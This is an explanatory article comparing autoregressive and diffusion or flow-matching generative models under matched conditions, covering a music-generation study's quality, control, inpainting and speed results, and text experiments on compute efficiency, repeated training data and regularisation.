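Released music generators differ in training data, compression, size and sampling as well as in model family, so comparing two of them reveals little about autoregression or diffusion itself. Tal and colleagues tried to remove the other differences by training pairs of models from scratch, one autoregressive and one flow-matching, on the same music with the same encoder and nearly the same network.

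Both models trained on about 20,000 hours of mono recordings with text descriptions, licensed from two commercial libraries, Shutterstock and Pond5. They were tested on a separate private collection of 162 hours. Both used the transformer from the small version of MusicGen, with 24 layers and about 400 million parameters. They shared an encoder from the EnCodec codec. The autoregressive model used four tokens per frame, and the flow-matching model used one continuous vector per frame.

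The two models aren't perfectly matched. The flow-matching network has extra connections that carry the inputs of early layers directly to late ones, because these made a notable difference in early trials. They add about 7 million parameters, roughly the number the network saves by not needing token embedding tables. A larger problem is that the autoregressive model always uses discrete tokens and the flow-matching model always uses continuous vectors, so a gap between them could come from either the modeling method or the data representation.

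### Sound quality

For the main comparison, each model trained for a million updates on batches of 256 ten-second clips. That comes to about 711,000 hours of audio, or some 36 passes over the collection. Tal and colleagues trained separate versions at 25, 50 and 100 latent frames per second, and also tried flow matching on latents from a VAE that involves no quantisation. The FAD scores (lower is better) were:

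| Frames per second | Autoregressive | Flow matching, EnCodec | Flow matching, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

With the shared EnCodec representation, the autoregressive model had better FAD scores at every frame rate, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. Each FAD score is a single figure without a margin of error, so these gaps could easily be chance. Text-match scores differed by 0.02 at most. Ratings from a separate network that predicts human judgments were higher for the autoregressive model on enjoyment and musical complexity, and slightly higher for flow matching on production quality at the two lower frame rates.

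Going from 25 to 100 frames per second cost each family about 0.25, far more than the difference between the families. A higher frame rate makes the sequence longer, but it also changes what each frame represents. To separate the two effects, Tal and colleagues trained flow-matching models on longer clips and compared sequences with the same number of frames:

| Frames in the sequence | 25 per second | 50 per second | 100 per second |
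|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45 (20 s) | 0.48 (10 s) | |
| 1,000 | 0.51 (40 s) | 0.62 (20 s) | 0.68 (10 s) |

The lower frame rate gave better scores, even though the same number of frames covered more music. Tal and colleagues suggest that coarser frames leave fewer local dependencies for the model to get right.

The codec itself rebuilds real music more accurately at higher frame rates, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.7 decibels at 100 frames per second and only 5.5 at 25. Yet the most accurate version led to the worst generated music. For this reason, *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate the representation and the generative model together. The VAE results support this advice, because flow matching scored much worse with the VAE than with EnCodec even though the two rebuild music about equally well. However, Tal and colleagues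 warn that they had adapted the VAE's settings to match sizes and may not have found the best ones.

The results look different on MusicCaps, a public benchmark of clips from YouTube:

| Frames per second | Autoregressive | Flow matching, EnCodec |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| 50 | 3.55 | 5.65 |
| 100 | 3.52 | 6.02 |

On MusicCaps, the autoregressive model leads in FAD by 1.4 to 2.5, and its score improves as the frame rate rises. Tal and colleagues give these figures little weight because the dataset's recordings and captions vary so much in quality. That justifies distrusting small differences, but these are large. The gap may arise because FAD measures resemblance to the reference set, whose recordings are often noisy. The flow-matching model had the higher predicted production quality on MusicCaps at all three frame rates (7.47 against 6.63 at the highest), so it may have scored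 worse partly because it sounded cleaner than the reference. The finding that frame rate matters more than model family therefore holds only for the private test set.

### Following chords, melody and drums

A text prompt describes a clip as a whole, but a musician may also want to specify which chord sounds at which moment. Tal and colleagues trained more models, at 50 frames per second, that accept a chord progression, a melody and a drum track. They took the method from JASCO, their group's earlier flow-matching model, described in *Joint Audio and Symbolic Conditioning for Temporally Controlled Text-to-Music Generation* (2024). Automatic tools labelled every frame of the training music with one of 193 chords, the most prominent melody note and a coarse code for the drums. The network receives these labels frame by frame alongside its normal input. The researchers hid some labels at random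 during training so a user can supply one control or all three.

To measure how closely the output followed the requested chords, beats and melody, the researchers ran similar tools on it. Chord overlap is the time during which the requested and generated chords agree, as a share of the total time they cover. The beat score counts downbeats that fall within 50 milliseconds of the right place, and melody similarity compares the strength of the twelve notes of the scale over time.

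| Controls supplied | Model | Chord overlap | Beat score | Melody similarity | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Autoregressive | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| All three | Flow matching | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| One at a time | Autoregressive | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.01–1.53 |
| One at a time | Flow matching | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.16–1.45 |

The autoregressive model followed chords and melodies much more closely than the flow-matching model, and the two followed drums about equally well. The difference may be surprising, because the flow-matching model has access to the whole chord progression at every step, while the autoregressive model has access only to the part up to the current frame. Tal and colleagues didn't test what caused it.

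Both models produced less realistic music when they were given controls. Without controls their FAD was 0.47 and 0.48, and with all three it rose to 0.72 and 0.78. Tal and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate in the autoregressive model. To satisfy the controls, it may pick a token that would otherwise be unlikely, and it then has to continue from that token. They looked for signs of this in the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. With controls, the entropy was lower than usual for about the first 50 steps, or one second of music, and higher afterwards.

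That pattern fits the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete, because flow matching doesn't choose tokens one after another and still lost slightly more realism (0.30 against 0.25). The automatic labels could have affected both models, since no output can match both the chord and melody labels for a passage if the two tools produce conflicting ones.

Conflicting labels could also explain why chord overlap rose when the user supplied only chords, even though a correct melody should help a model find the right chord. Tal and colleagues conclude that the autoregressive model is more prone to such conflicts because its overlap rose further, from 0.57 to 0.70. But the relative gains were almost equal, at 23% for the autoregressive model and 21% for the other.

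### Replacing a passage

Inpainting replaces part of a recording with a new passage that fits what comes before and after. A producer can use it to replace a few bars in a recording they otherwise like. Tal and colleagues removed five seconds from each ten-second clip and had the models fill the gap.

An autoregressive model normally can't use what comes after a gap when filling it, so the researchers rearranged the training clips. They cut each clip into a beginning, a middle and an end, marked the parts with special tokens and put the middle last. The model could then generate the middle as an ordinary continuation, with the beginning and end already in its context.

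Flow matching can fill a gap without rearranging the sequence. In the version trained for editing, the sampler put the true latents back into the known parts before every step and let the network change only the gap. A zero-shot version used the ordinary text-to-music model, with no training for editing. It first ran the flow backwards, turning the real clip into noise and saving every intermediate stage. It then generated from fresh noise, overwriting the known parts with the matching saved stage at each step.

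Human raters heard the results with the replaced passage highlighted and scored them from 1 to 10, with about 250 judgements behind each average:

| | Real recording | Autoregressive | Flow matching, trained for editing | Flow matching, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transitions (human) | 8.78 | 7.57 | 8.11 | 7.09 |
| Match with surroundings (human) | 8.81 | 7.22 | 7.93 | 6.78 |
| FAD (lower is better) | | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
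| Text match | | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Predicted enjoyment | | 7.31 | 7.31 | 7.40 |

The raters clearly preferred trained flow matching, and its 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with the autoregressive model's on either question. The autoregressive model often left an audible seam at the edges of the new passage. Some of the zero-shot version's passages fitted perfectly, but others turned into unrelated music. Tal and colleagues think this version would need settings tuned for each clip, or a better sampler.

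The automatic scores contradict the raters' judgments. The autoregressive model had the best FAD, and the zero-shot version, which the raters liked least, had the best text match and the best predicted enjoyment. None of these scores compares the new passage with its surroundings. FAD applies to a whole set of clips, so a passage with the wrong instruments may barely worsen the score as long as it sounds like real music of some kind. A seam lasts only a moment, so it hardly changes a clip's average.

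The main quality comparison used the same automatic scores, with no listening test to check them. For the edits, those scores gave nearly the reverse of the listeners' ranking, so the autoregressive model's lead of a few hundredths in FAD is weak evidence that people would prefer its music.

### Speed

Each family's speed depends on how much computation it can avoid repeating. In a transformer, every position in the sequence produces a "key" and a "value". The key helps determine how much attention other positions give to that position, and the value is the information they take from it. In an autoregressive model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same once its tokens are in place. The software can store them and compute new keys and values only for the newest position, a technique called key–value caching. A flow-matching model changes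 every position at every sampling step, so it must recompute all the keys and values each time.

Tal and colleagues estimate the cost of attention for a batch of $B$ clips, each $T$ frames long, where $D$ is the width of the network, $K$ the number of sampling steps and $C$ the amount of arithmetic the graphics processor (GPU) can do in parallel:

$$\text{autoregressive: } T\cdot\max\left(\frac{BDT}{C},\,1\right)\qquad\text{flow matching: } K\cdot\max\left(\frac{BDT^2}{C},\,1\right)$$

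The 1 is the minimum time for a pass through the network when the GPU has capacity to spare. In that case, a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second ($T$ = 250) takes the autoregressive model 250 units of time, while flow matching with 50 sampling steps ($K$ = 50) takes only 50. Once both fractions exceed 1, the times become $BDT^2/C$ for the autoregressive model and $K$ times that for flow matching, so the autoregressive model is 50 times faster. By these formulas, flow matching is therefore faster for a few clips at a time and autoregression is faster for large batches.

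Measurements on a single A100 GPU showed the same tendency, but the autoregressive model needed larger batches to catch up and its advantage was much smaller. Its speed rose steadily with batch size, reaching 6.5 ten-second clips per second at 256. Flow matching with 50 steps gained little beyond a batch size of 8 and levelled off near 3.5 clips per second. The autoregressive model overtook it only in batches larger than 64, and flow matching stayed faster for clips longer than about 20 seconds.

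The formulas leave out memory traffic. An autoregressive model fetches all its weights and the growing cache from memory for every frame it generates, but does little arithmetic with them. When Tal and colleagues cut the networks to two layers, the timings followed the formulas. As they added layers, the autoregressive model fell behind.

A service that handles many requests at once could therefore benefit from autoregression, while a musician generating one clip at a time would usually get the clip sooner with flow matching. Waiting time also depends on whether playback can start before the clip is finished. Modrzejewski and colleagues list streaming among the strengths that autoregression brings to hybrid systems, and *Next Tokens Denoising for Speech Synthesis* (2025) attributes the lower latency of autoregressive speech models to caching.

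These speeds are hard to compare fairly, because the quality of flow matching depends on the number of steps. The best flow-matching scores came from Dopri5, a solver that estimates its own error and adjusts its steps accordingly. With Euler's method and a fixed number of steps, FAD was worse:

| Method | 25 frames per second | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Flow matching, Dopri5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
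| Flow matching, 200 Euler steps | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Flow matching, 50 Euler steps | 0.74 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Flow matching, 25 Euler steps | 0.99 | 1.87 | 2.91 |
| Flow matching, 10 Euler steps | 4.16 | 4.92 | 12.3 |

With ten steps, flow matching was faster than the autoregressive model at every batch size, but its quality was much worse. Even with 50 steps, which produced at most 3.5 clips per second, its FAD was clearly worse than the autoregressive model's. At 25 frames per second, using 200 steps nearly closes the gap, but it takes four times as many passes as 50 steps, which would cut the maximum speed to roughly 0.9 clips per second. At equal quality, autoregression therefore has a larger speed advantage for big batches than the 50-step figures suggest, and it should overtake flow matching at a smaller batch size.

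The collapse at ten steps isn't inherent to flow matching. Tal and colleagues hadn't trained their model to generate in so few steps. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe systems that generate music faster than it plays, using distillation (training a model to reproduce in a few steps what another does in many) and related methods.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity*, report that text-to-speech systems now run their flow-matching decoders in just two to four Euler steps. With two steps, the words remain as intelligible as before, but the resemblance to the target speaker's voice drops by one to six points.

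Lee and Choi traced most of that loss to guidance on the first step. The network starts from pure noise, so it can only predict an average over everything that fits the condition. Guidance therefore pushes every sample in nearly the same direction, and a long first step makes the push large. Turning guidance off for that step recovered 84–91% of the lost resemblance in two versions of the CosyVoice speech system, without retraining. CosyVoice's decoders have an easier task than a text-to-music model, though, because a language model has already generated tokens that determine most of their output.

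### Training budget and limits

The million-update runs take a lot of compute, so Tal and colleagues also trained models for 500,000 updates with batches of 8 to 256 clips. Flow matching came close to its best FAD and predicted ratings with batches of 32. At ten seconds per clip, that is about 44,000 hours of audio, a sixteenth of what the main models processed. The autoregressive model gained more from larger batches and almost reached its best FAD at 256. For text match, however, flow matching kept improving with larger batches, while the autoregressive model changed little above 16.

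This favours flow matching for a developer with a small budget, at least for sound quality. The experiment measures how much computing each family needs, but not how much distinct music, because all the models were trained on the same 20,000 hours and none on a smaller collection.

Tal and colleagues acknowledge that other model sizes, architectures or samplers could change the results. They tested only one size and trained most of their models on ten-second clips, which are too short to show whether either family can keep a song coherent from verse to chorus. The training and test recordings are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. They also didn't test for memorisation, although the main models had made about 36 passes over the training music and FAD doesn't penalise copying.

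### Other matched experiments in audio

Few other studies in audio compare the families under equal conditions. *Rethinking Language Model-Based Generative Speech Enhancement in the Latent Space* (2026) notes that research on cleaning up noisy speech lacked a broad and fair comparison, and sets up a common framework for six methods. Three experiments on narrower tasks help resolve the main ambiguity in the music study by giving both families the same kind of data, either continuous or discrete.

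*Symbolic Music Generation with Diffusion Models* (Mittal, Engel and colleagues, 2021) compares a diffusion model and an autoregressive model trained on the same continuous data. Melodies of 64 bars, stored as notes instead of sound, were compressed into sequences of 32 vectors. Each model trained on these for 6.5 hours on the same type of GPU. The networks were the same up to the output layer, which was much larger in the autoregressive model, giving it 38 million parameters to the diffusion model's 26 million.

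Mittal and colleagues measured how much pitch and note length changed from one group of bars to the next, and scored how closely this matched the training music, with 1 as a perfect match. For pitch, diffusion scored 0.99 on the average and 0.90 on the variance, against 0.93 and 0.68 for autoregression. The autoregressive model did better on the Fréchet distance between generated and real vectors, where lower is better, with 1.26 against 1.66 for diffusion. Real melodies that neither model had trained on scored 1.24. Here, too, the ranking depends on the measure. The Fréchet distance ignores the order of the vectors, so it can't detect a melody that loses coherence as it goes on. Mittal and colleagues attribute the autoregressive model's drift to teacher forcing, under which it never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

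Their diffusion model could also fill in the middle 32 bars of a melody without extra training. The autoregressive model couldn't take the ending into account, a problem Tal and colleagues later solved by rearranging the clips.

Wu, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *DDSynth-RL*, used discrete tokens for both families. Their models listen to a sound and work out the synthesizer settings that would reproduce it. The synthesizer, Dexed, imitates the Yamaha DX7, and the models had to choose 105 tokens: 102 for its controls and three for the pitch, loudness and length of the note. An autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model shared the same type of encoder and network. Wu and colleagues also trained a flow-matching model, which had a different encoder and treated the settings as continuous numbers. The table gives two of their seven measures of the difference between the target sound and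 the result, averaged over 200 examples:

| Test sounds | Measure (lower is better) | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Dexed | Timbre distance (wMFCC) | 6.30 | 6.65 | 7.83 |
| From Dexed | CLAP distance | 0.128 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| From other instruments | Timbre distance (wMFCC) | 10.85 | 10.04 | 12.60 |
| From other instruments | CLAP distance | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.523 |

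With the same tokens, the two families performed similarly, and which did better on unfamiliar sounds depended on the measure. Flow matching did clearly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its treating discrete settings as continuous, although the different encoder may have contributed.

Synthesizer settings have no natural sequence, and when Wu and colleagues shuffled the order they had designed by hand, the autoregressive model learned more slowly and made more errors. Masked diffusion avoids this problem because at each step it fills in whichever setting it predicts with the most confidence. Here it filled only one setting at a time, so it didn't save any passes.

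Speech does have a natural order, and generating it in that order seems to help. *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three models trained on about 580 hours of English speech to read text aloud in a voice given by a short sample. All three used the same speech tokens, transformer backbone and decoder. One was autoregressive, and one filled in masked tokens in any order. The third was a hybrid that predicted all the missing tokens at each step but kept only the leftmost ones, about 1% of the clip, generating the speech from beginning to end in 100 steps.

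| Model | Word errors | Similarity to the voice | Seconds of computing per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 4.00% | 0.716 | 0.21 |
| Masked, any order | 4.52% | 0.703 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | 2.58% | 0.710 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid with a second pass | 2.23% | 0.716 | 0.06 |

The word errors come from a speech recogniser's transcript of the output. The autoregressive model was somewhat more accurate than the masked one but took twice as long. The hybrid made far fewer errors than either and was the fastest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to combining the order of speech with context from both sides. The second pass uses another network of the same size to redo the tokens with the lowest confidence.

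The researchers invented the hybrid themselves, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other two. The error rate is also a poor measure of how natural the speech sounds. Real recordings passed through the same tokens and decoder scored 2.94%, a higher error rate than either version of the hybrid.

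## Matched experiments in text: quality, diversity and the need for data

Experiments on text have varied both the amount of distinct training data, which the music experiment did not, and the number of epochs (passes over the data). Autoregressive models learn faster from fresh text, but diffusion models can keep improving for much longer on repeated text. Researchers disagree about how much of diffusion's advantage on repeated text comes from diffusion itself and how much comes from unsuitable training settings for the autoregressive models.

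### Learning from fresh text

In 2024, Nie and colleagues, who went on to build LLaDA, estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of arithmetic. A common rule puts it at

$$C\approx 6ND$$

for a network with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, counting repeats. On a fixed budget, a larger network can process less text, so each budget has a best size of network. Researchers find the lowest loss at several budgets, fit a curve for each family, and read off how much compute each family needs for the same loss.

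Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated this with about 1,700 models. Using the scoring method of 2024, they found that diffusion needed 17.8 times the compute. That method relies on the bound from the training loss, which averages over random orders of filling the blanks. In practice, the model usually fills the blank it can predict with most confidence. If that rule is fixed and one blank is filled per step, the exact probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities in the order the rule picks. Scored this way, the same trained models needed 12.8 times the compute.

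The exact method lowers the diffusion loss only slightly. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the fitted curves give diffusion models a loss per token of 2.83 by the bound and 2.78 by the exact method, compared with about 2.38 for autoregressive models. Loss falls so slowly with compute that this difference of 0.05 moves the ratio from about 18 to about 13.

Wang and colleagues then trained hybrids that generate blocks of text in order and use masked diffusion within each block. The table shows how much compute they needed relative to an autoregressive model:

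| Tokens per block | Single network, by the bound | Single network, exact | Encoder–decoder, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | |
| 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The encoder–decoder version saves compute because separate parts of the network process finished text and blanks. Most of the remaining improvement comes from smaller blocks, and a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive. The factor of 3.0 therefore applies to a hybrid that can fill at most four tokens at a time. For masked diffusion over the whole text, *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) gives a factor of 14 by the bound, and 20 to 27 for other kinds of text diffusion.

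In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, an autoregressive model learns from its prediction at every token, while a masked diffusion model learns only from the masked tokens, which make up half the tokens on average. Second, the autoregressive model trains on a single token order, while the diffusion model has to learn many.

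### Fluent stories and varied stories

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the text written by two small models, one autoregressive and one diffusion. Both trained on 50 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 20,000 steps (about 6.6 epochs) on the same type of GPU. Training took 108 minutes for the autoregressive model and 113 for the diffusion model, so diffusion takes more compute to train because it needs more steps, not because each step is slower.

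The autoregressive model's loss on unseen stories reached its minimum of 1.589 at step 14,000, after about 4.6 epochs, and had risen to 1.622 by the end of training. This is overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training texts while getting worse on new ones. The diffusion model's loss was still falling when training stopped. Its final value of 3.412 isn't comparable with the autoregressive model's loss because it averages over masked tokens only.

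Vicentino then generated 1,000 stories with each model. Of the autoregressive stories, 99.8% began with the word "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion stories. The diffusion stories were more varied but contained more grammatical mistakes than the autoregressive ones, which were fluent but repetitive. The comparison of grammar is based on reading samples, without a score or a panel of raters.

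After the opening words, the two models differed little in diversity. Distinct word pairs made up 29.7% of all pairs for diffusion and 27.5% for autoregression, and the autoregressive model had slightly more distinct four-word sequences. These stories usually begin with "Once upon a time", so the autoregressive model was reproducing a real feature of its data. One published diffusion sample finishes a story and then starts another with "Once upon a time", which suggests that the model was trained on passages cut from the middle of stories.

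The sampling settings also differed. Vicentino applied a repetition penalty to the diffusion model and reports none for the autoregressive one. The diffusion model had 163 million parameters and the autoregressive model had 124 million, and each was trained only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that diffusion itself produces more variety.

### Hundreds of epochs on the same text

The 16-fold estimate assumed a steady supply of new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested what happens when the supply runs out. They trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of web text. Some runs lasted 800 epochs. The two families shared a network design and training settings, which came from earlier work on autoregressive models. With 100 million unique tokens, the results were:

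| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one epoch, at the recommended size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs at the best loss | 50 | 500 |
| FLOPs at the best loss | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.24 × 10²⁰ |

After one epoch the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. Its loss was close to the 10.8 or so that uniform guessing among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would give. After 500 epochs its loss was 0.16 lower than the best autoregressive model's, so it gave the correct token at least 17% more probability on average. The true lead could be larger, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the loss. But the diffusion model needed about 29 times as much compute.

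Diffusion's lead mostly carried over to standard tests of language ability. The best diffusion model trained on 100 million unique tokens beat its autoregressive counterpart on eight of nine tests. With 500 million, diffusion won seven of nine, and its largest lead was on science exam questions, where it scored 79.1% against 67.8%.

To express what repetition is worth, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had devised in 2023 for autoregressive models. It assumes that each further pass over the same text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives the number of fresh tokens that would have taught the model as much. For $U$ unique tokens and $E$ epochs, this effective amount of data is approximately

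$$D'=U+U\,R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

The constant $R$ measures how well a model family tolerates repeated training data. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated it at about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models, though elsewhere in their paper they give 32 and 513. At these values, each pass over the data is worth about 3% less than the last for an autoregressive model and 0.2% less for a diffusion model.

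Take 100 million unique tokens and 100 epochs, so that the model processes 10 billion tokens in all. With $R=31$, the exponent is −99/31, or −3.19, and the bracket comes to 0.959. The effective data is then 100 million × (1 + 31 × 0.959), or about 3.1 billion tokens. With $R=494$, the bracket is only 0.182, but multiplying by 494 gives 89.7, and the total is about 9.1 billion. The difference grows with further repetition:

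| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens, autoregressive | Effective tokens, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.39 billion | 0.40 billion |
| 100 | 10 billion | 3.1 billion | 9.1 billion |
| 500 | 50 billion | 3.2 billion | 31.5 billion |

These figures compare each family's use of repeated text with its own use of fresh text. A diffusion model learns less from each fresh token, so the figures don't mean that it learns three times as much in 100 epochs. The formula also can't describe overfitting, because its effective data never falls, whereas the autoregressive models got worse when trained for too long. This may be why it explained 76% of the variation in the autoregressive models' losses, compared with 98% for diffusion.

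### When diffusion overtakes

Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimated how much compute diffusion needs to draw level with autoregression on a given amount of unique text:

$$\log_{10}U=0.460\,\log_{10}C-1.050$$

For 100 million unique tokens, $\log_{10}U$ is 8, so $\log_{10}C$ is 9.05 / 0.46, or 19.67. Diffusion models should start to outperform autoregressive models at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Each doubling of the unique data multiplies this threshold by about 4.5.

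The formula is based on datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens, and it seems to fail well outside that range. For 10 billion tokens, it gives a threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOPs. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs. By the $6ND$ rule, each run took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a seventieth of the threshold. Yet the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on one pair of coding tests, and near the end on another pair. The comparison isn't exact, because the formula compares the best model of each family by loss on web text, while Ni and colleagues compared models of equal size by coding scores. Still, the formula looks too unreliable for planning a large training run.

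In their main experiments, Ni and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens of web text, counting repeats, and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 to 96 billion. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, so they describe diffusion as more than three times as data-efficient. With more unique text, the autoregressive model stayed ahead for longer, often to the end of the run. Better-quality text also delayed the point at which the diffusion model overtook it.

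Diffusion models overtook autoregressive models earlier in training when the models were larger. After 96 epochs on one billion unique tokens, increasing the size from one billion to eight billion parameters made the autoregressive models worse and the diffusion models better. Ni and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, compared with 41% for the autoregressive model. On the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the diffusion model scored 33% and the autoregressive model 29%.

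Diffusion models also overfit, but later than autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models for up to 1,000 epochs and found that loss on unseen text eventually rose, sooner for larger models and smaller datasets. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their full potential. Generation also takes more compute. With one step per token and no key–value caching, a diffusion model does 16 times as much arithmetic as an autoregressive model with caching to generate 16 tokens, and 4,700 times as much to generate 4,096 tokens.

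Ni and colleagues also found that test scores can keep rising after the loss on unseen text has started to rise. This can happen because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer has the highest probability under the model. Suppose the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 on the correct answer and from 2.5 to 3.2 on a wrong one. The loss is now higher on both answers, but the gap in favour of the correct one has grown from 0.5 to 0.8.

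### Token order or weak regularisation?

Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that diffusion tolerates repeated training data because it learns to predict tokens in many different orders. To test this, they trained autoregressive models with 278 million parameters, one on text in the normal order only and others on text in up to 16 orders. They tested all the models on normal left-to-right text. Models trained on more orders had a lower loss and overfitted later. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to that of diffusion.

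Prabhudesai and colleagues shuffled the tokens mildly, by adding random noise to each token's position and sorting the tokens by the result. Even in the most scrambled of the 16 orders, the noise had a standard deviation of only 15 places in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that varying the local order helps, but not that a model has to train on all orders, as diffusion models do. The variety may have helped simply by making the training text harder to memorise.

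Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, credit the masking rather than the order. They trained models with 600 million parameters on three billion unique tokens for 120 epochs. For one autoregressive model, they masked a random share of the input, as in diffusion, but still trained it to predict every next token. They call this token dropout. Other models used ordinary dropout, which switches off random values inside the network during training, or stronger weight decay, which shrinks its weights slightly at every step. Such methods are known as regularisation, and they keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

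| Model | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive with masked input | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, dropout 0.1 | 51.3% |

Masking the input closed nearly the whole gap, and the standard methods put the autoregressive model well ahead of diffusion. The dropout in the table was applied to the feed-forward layers, whereas dropout in the attention layers stopped the loss from rising but did little for the test scores. Gao and colleagues didn't try these methods on the diffusion model, so the comparison is between a well-regularised autoregressive model and a diffusion model with default settings.

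### The effect of strong weight decay

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied strong weight decay to both families and found that the usual value of 0.1 is far too weak for an autoregressive model trained many times on the same text. Both earlier comparisons on repeated text had given the two families identical settings. Ni and colleagues thought this unfair to diffusion, because developers had tuned those settings on autoregressive models, but the developers had tuned them for fresh text.

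Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million unique tokens of web text. They first reproduced diffusion's lead at a weight decay of 0.1, then searched for better autoregressive settings and gave the diffusion model the same, much stronger weight decay:

| Parameters | Autoregressive, weak decay | Diffusion, weak decay | Autoregressive, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
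| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters, diffusion went from leading by 0.28 to trailing by 0.06. Most of the advantage earlier papers reported therefore came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models.

The remaining difference of 0.06 doesn't establish that autoregression is ahead, because the diffusion loss of 3.48 is only an upper bound and the true value could be below autoregression's exact 3.42. Diffusion is still ahead where its bound is 3.60 and the exact autoregressive loss is 3.88, since its true loss can't be higher than the bound. In the fresh-text experiments of Wang and colleagues, exact scoring lowered the diffusion loss by about 0.05. A similar correction here would almost erase the difference at 257 million parameters and put diffusion ahead at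 664 million, though not at 140 million. Wang and colleagues used different models and data, so this only indicates the likely size of the uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues also tuned the two models unevenly. For the autoregressive model with 257 million parameters, they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.6, the peak learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.001, and the number of epochs from 8 to 16. For diffusion they changed only the weight decay. Each training step shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay, so the shrinkage at the peak learning rate became 80 times stronger for the autoregressive model but only 16 times stronger for diffusion. Diffusion might improve further with its own hyperparameter search.

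With weak regularisation, however, diffusion models improved for hundreds of epochs at settings that made autoregressive models overfit within a few dozen. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that random masking is itself a regulariser, and they asked whether it could help further when weight decay was already strong.

### Combining the two kinds of training

Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains an autoregressive model on a clean text $x$ and a partly masked copy $\tilde{x}$ at the same time:

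$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(\tilde{x})$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 and masked up to half of the tokens. The network and the way it generates stay the same, but each training step needs two passes instead of one. With strong weight decay already in use, the extra term lowered the loss at every model size and in every repeated run, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. It also helped on computer code.

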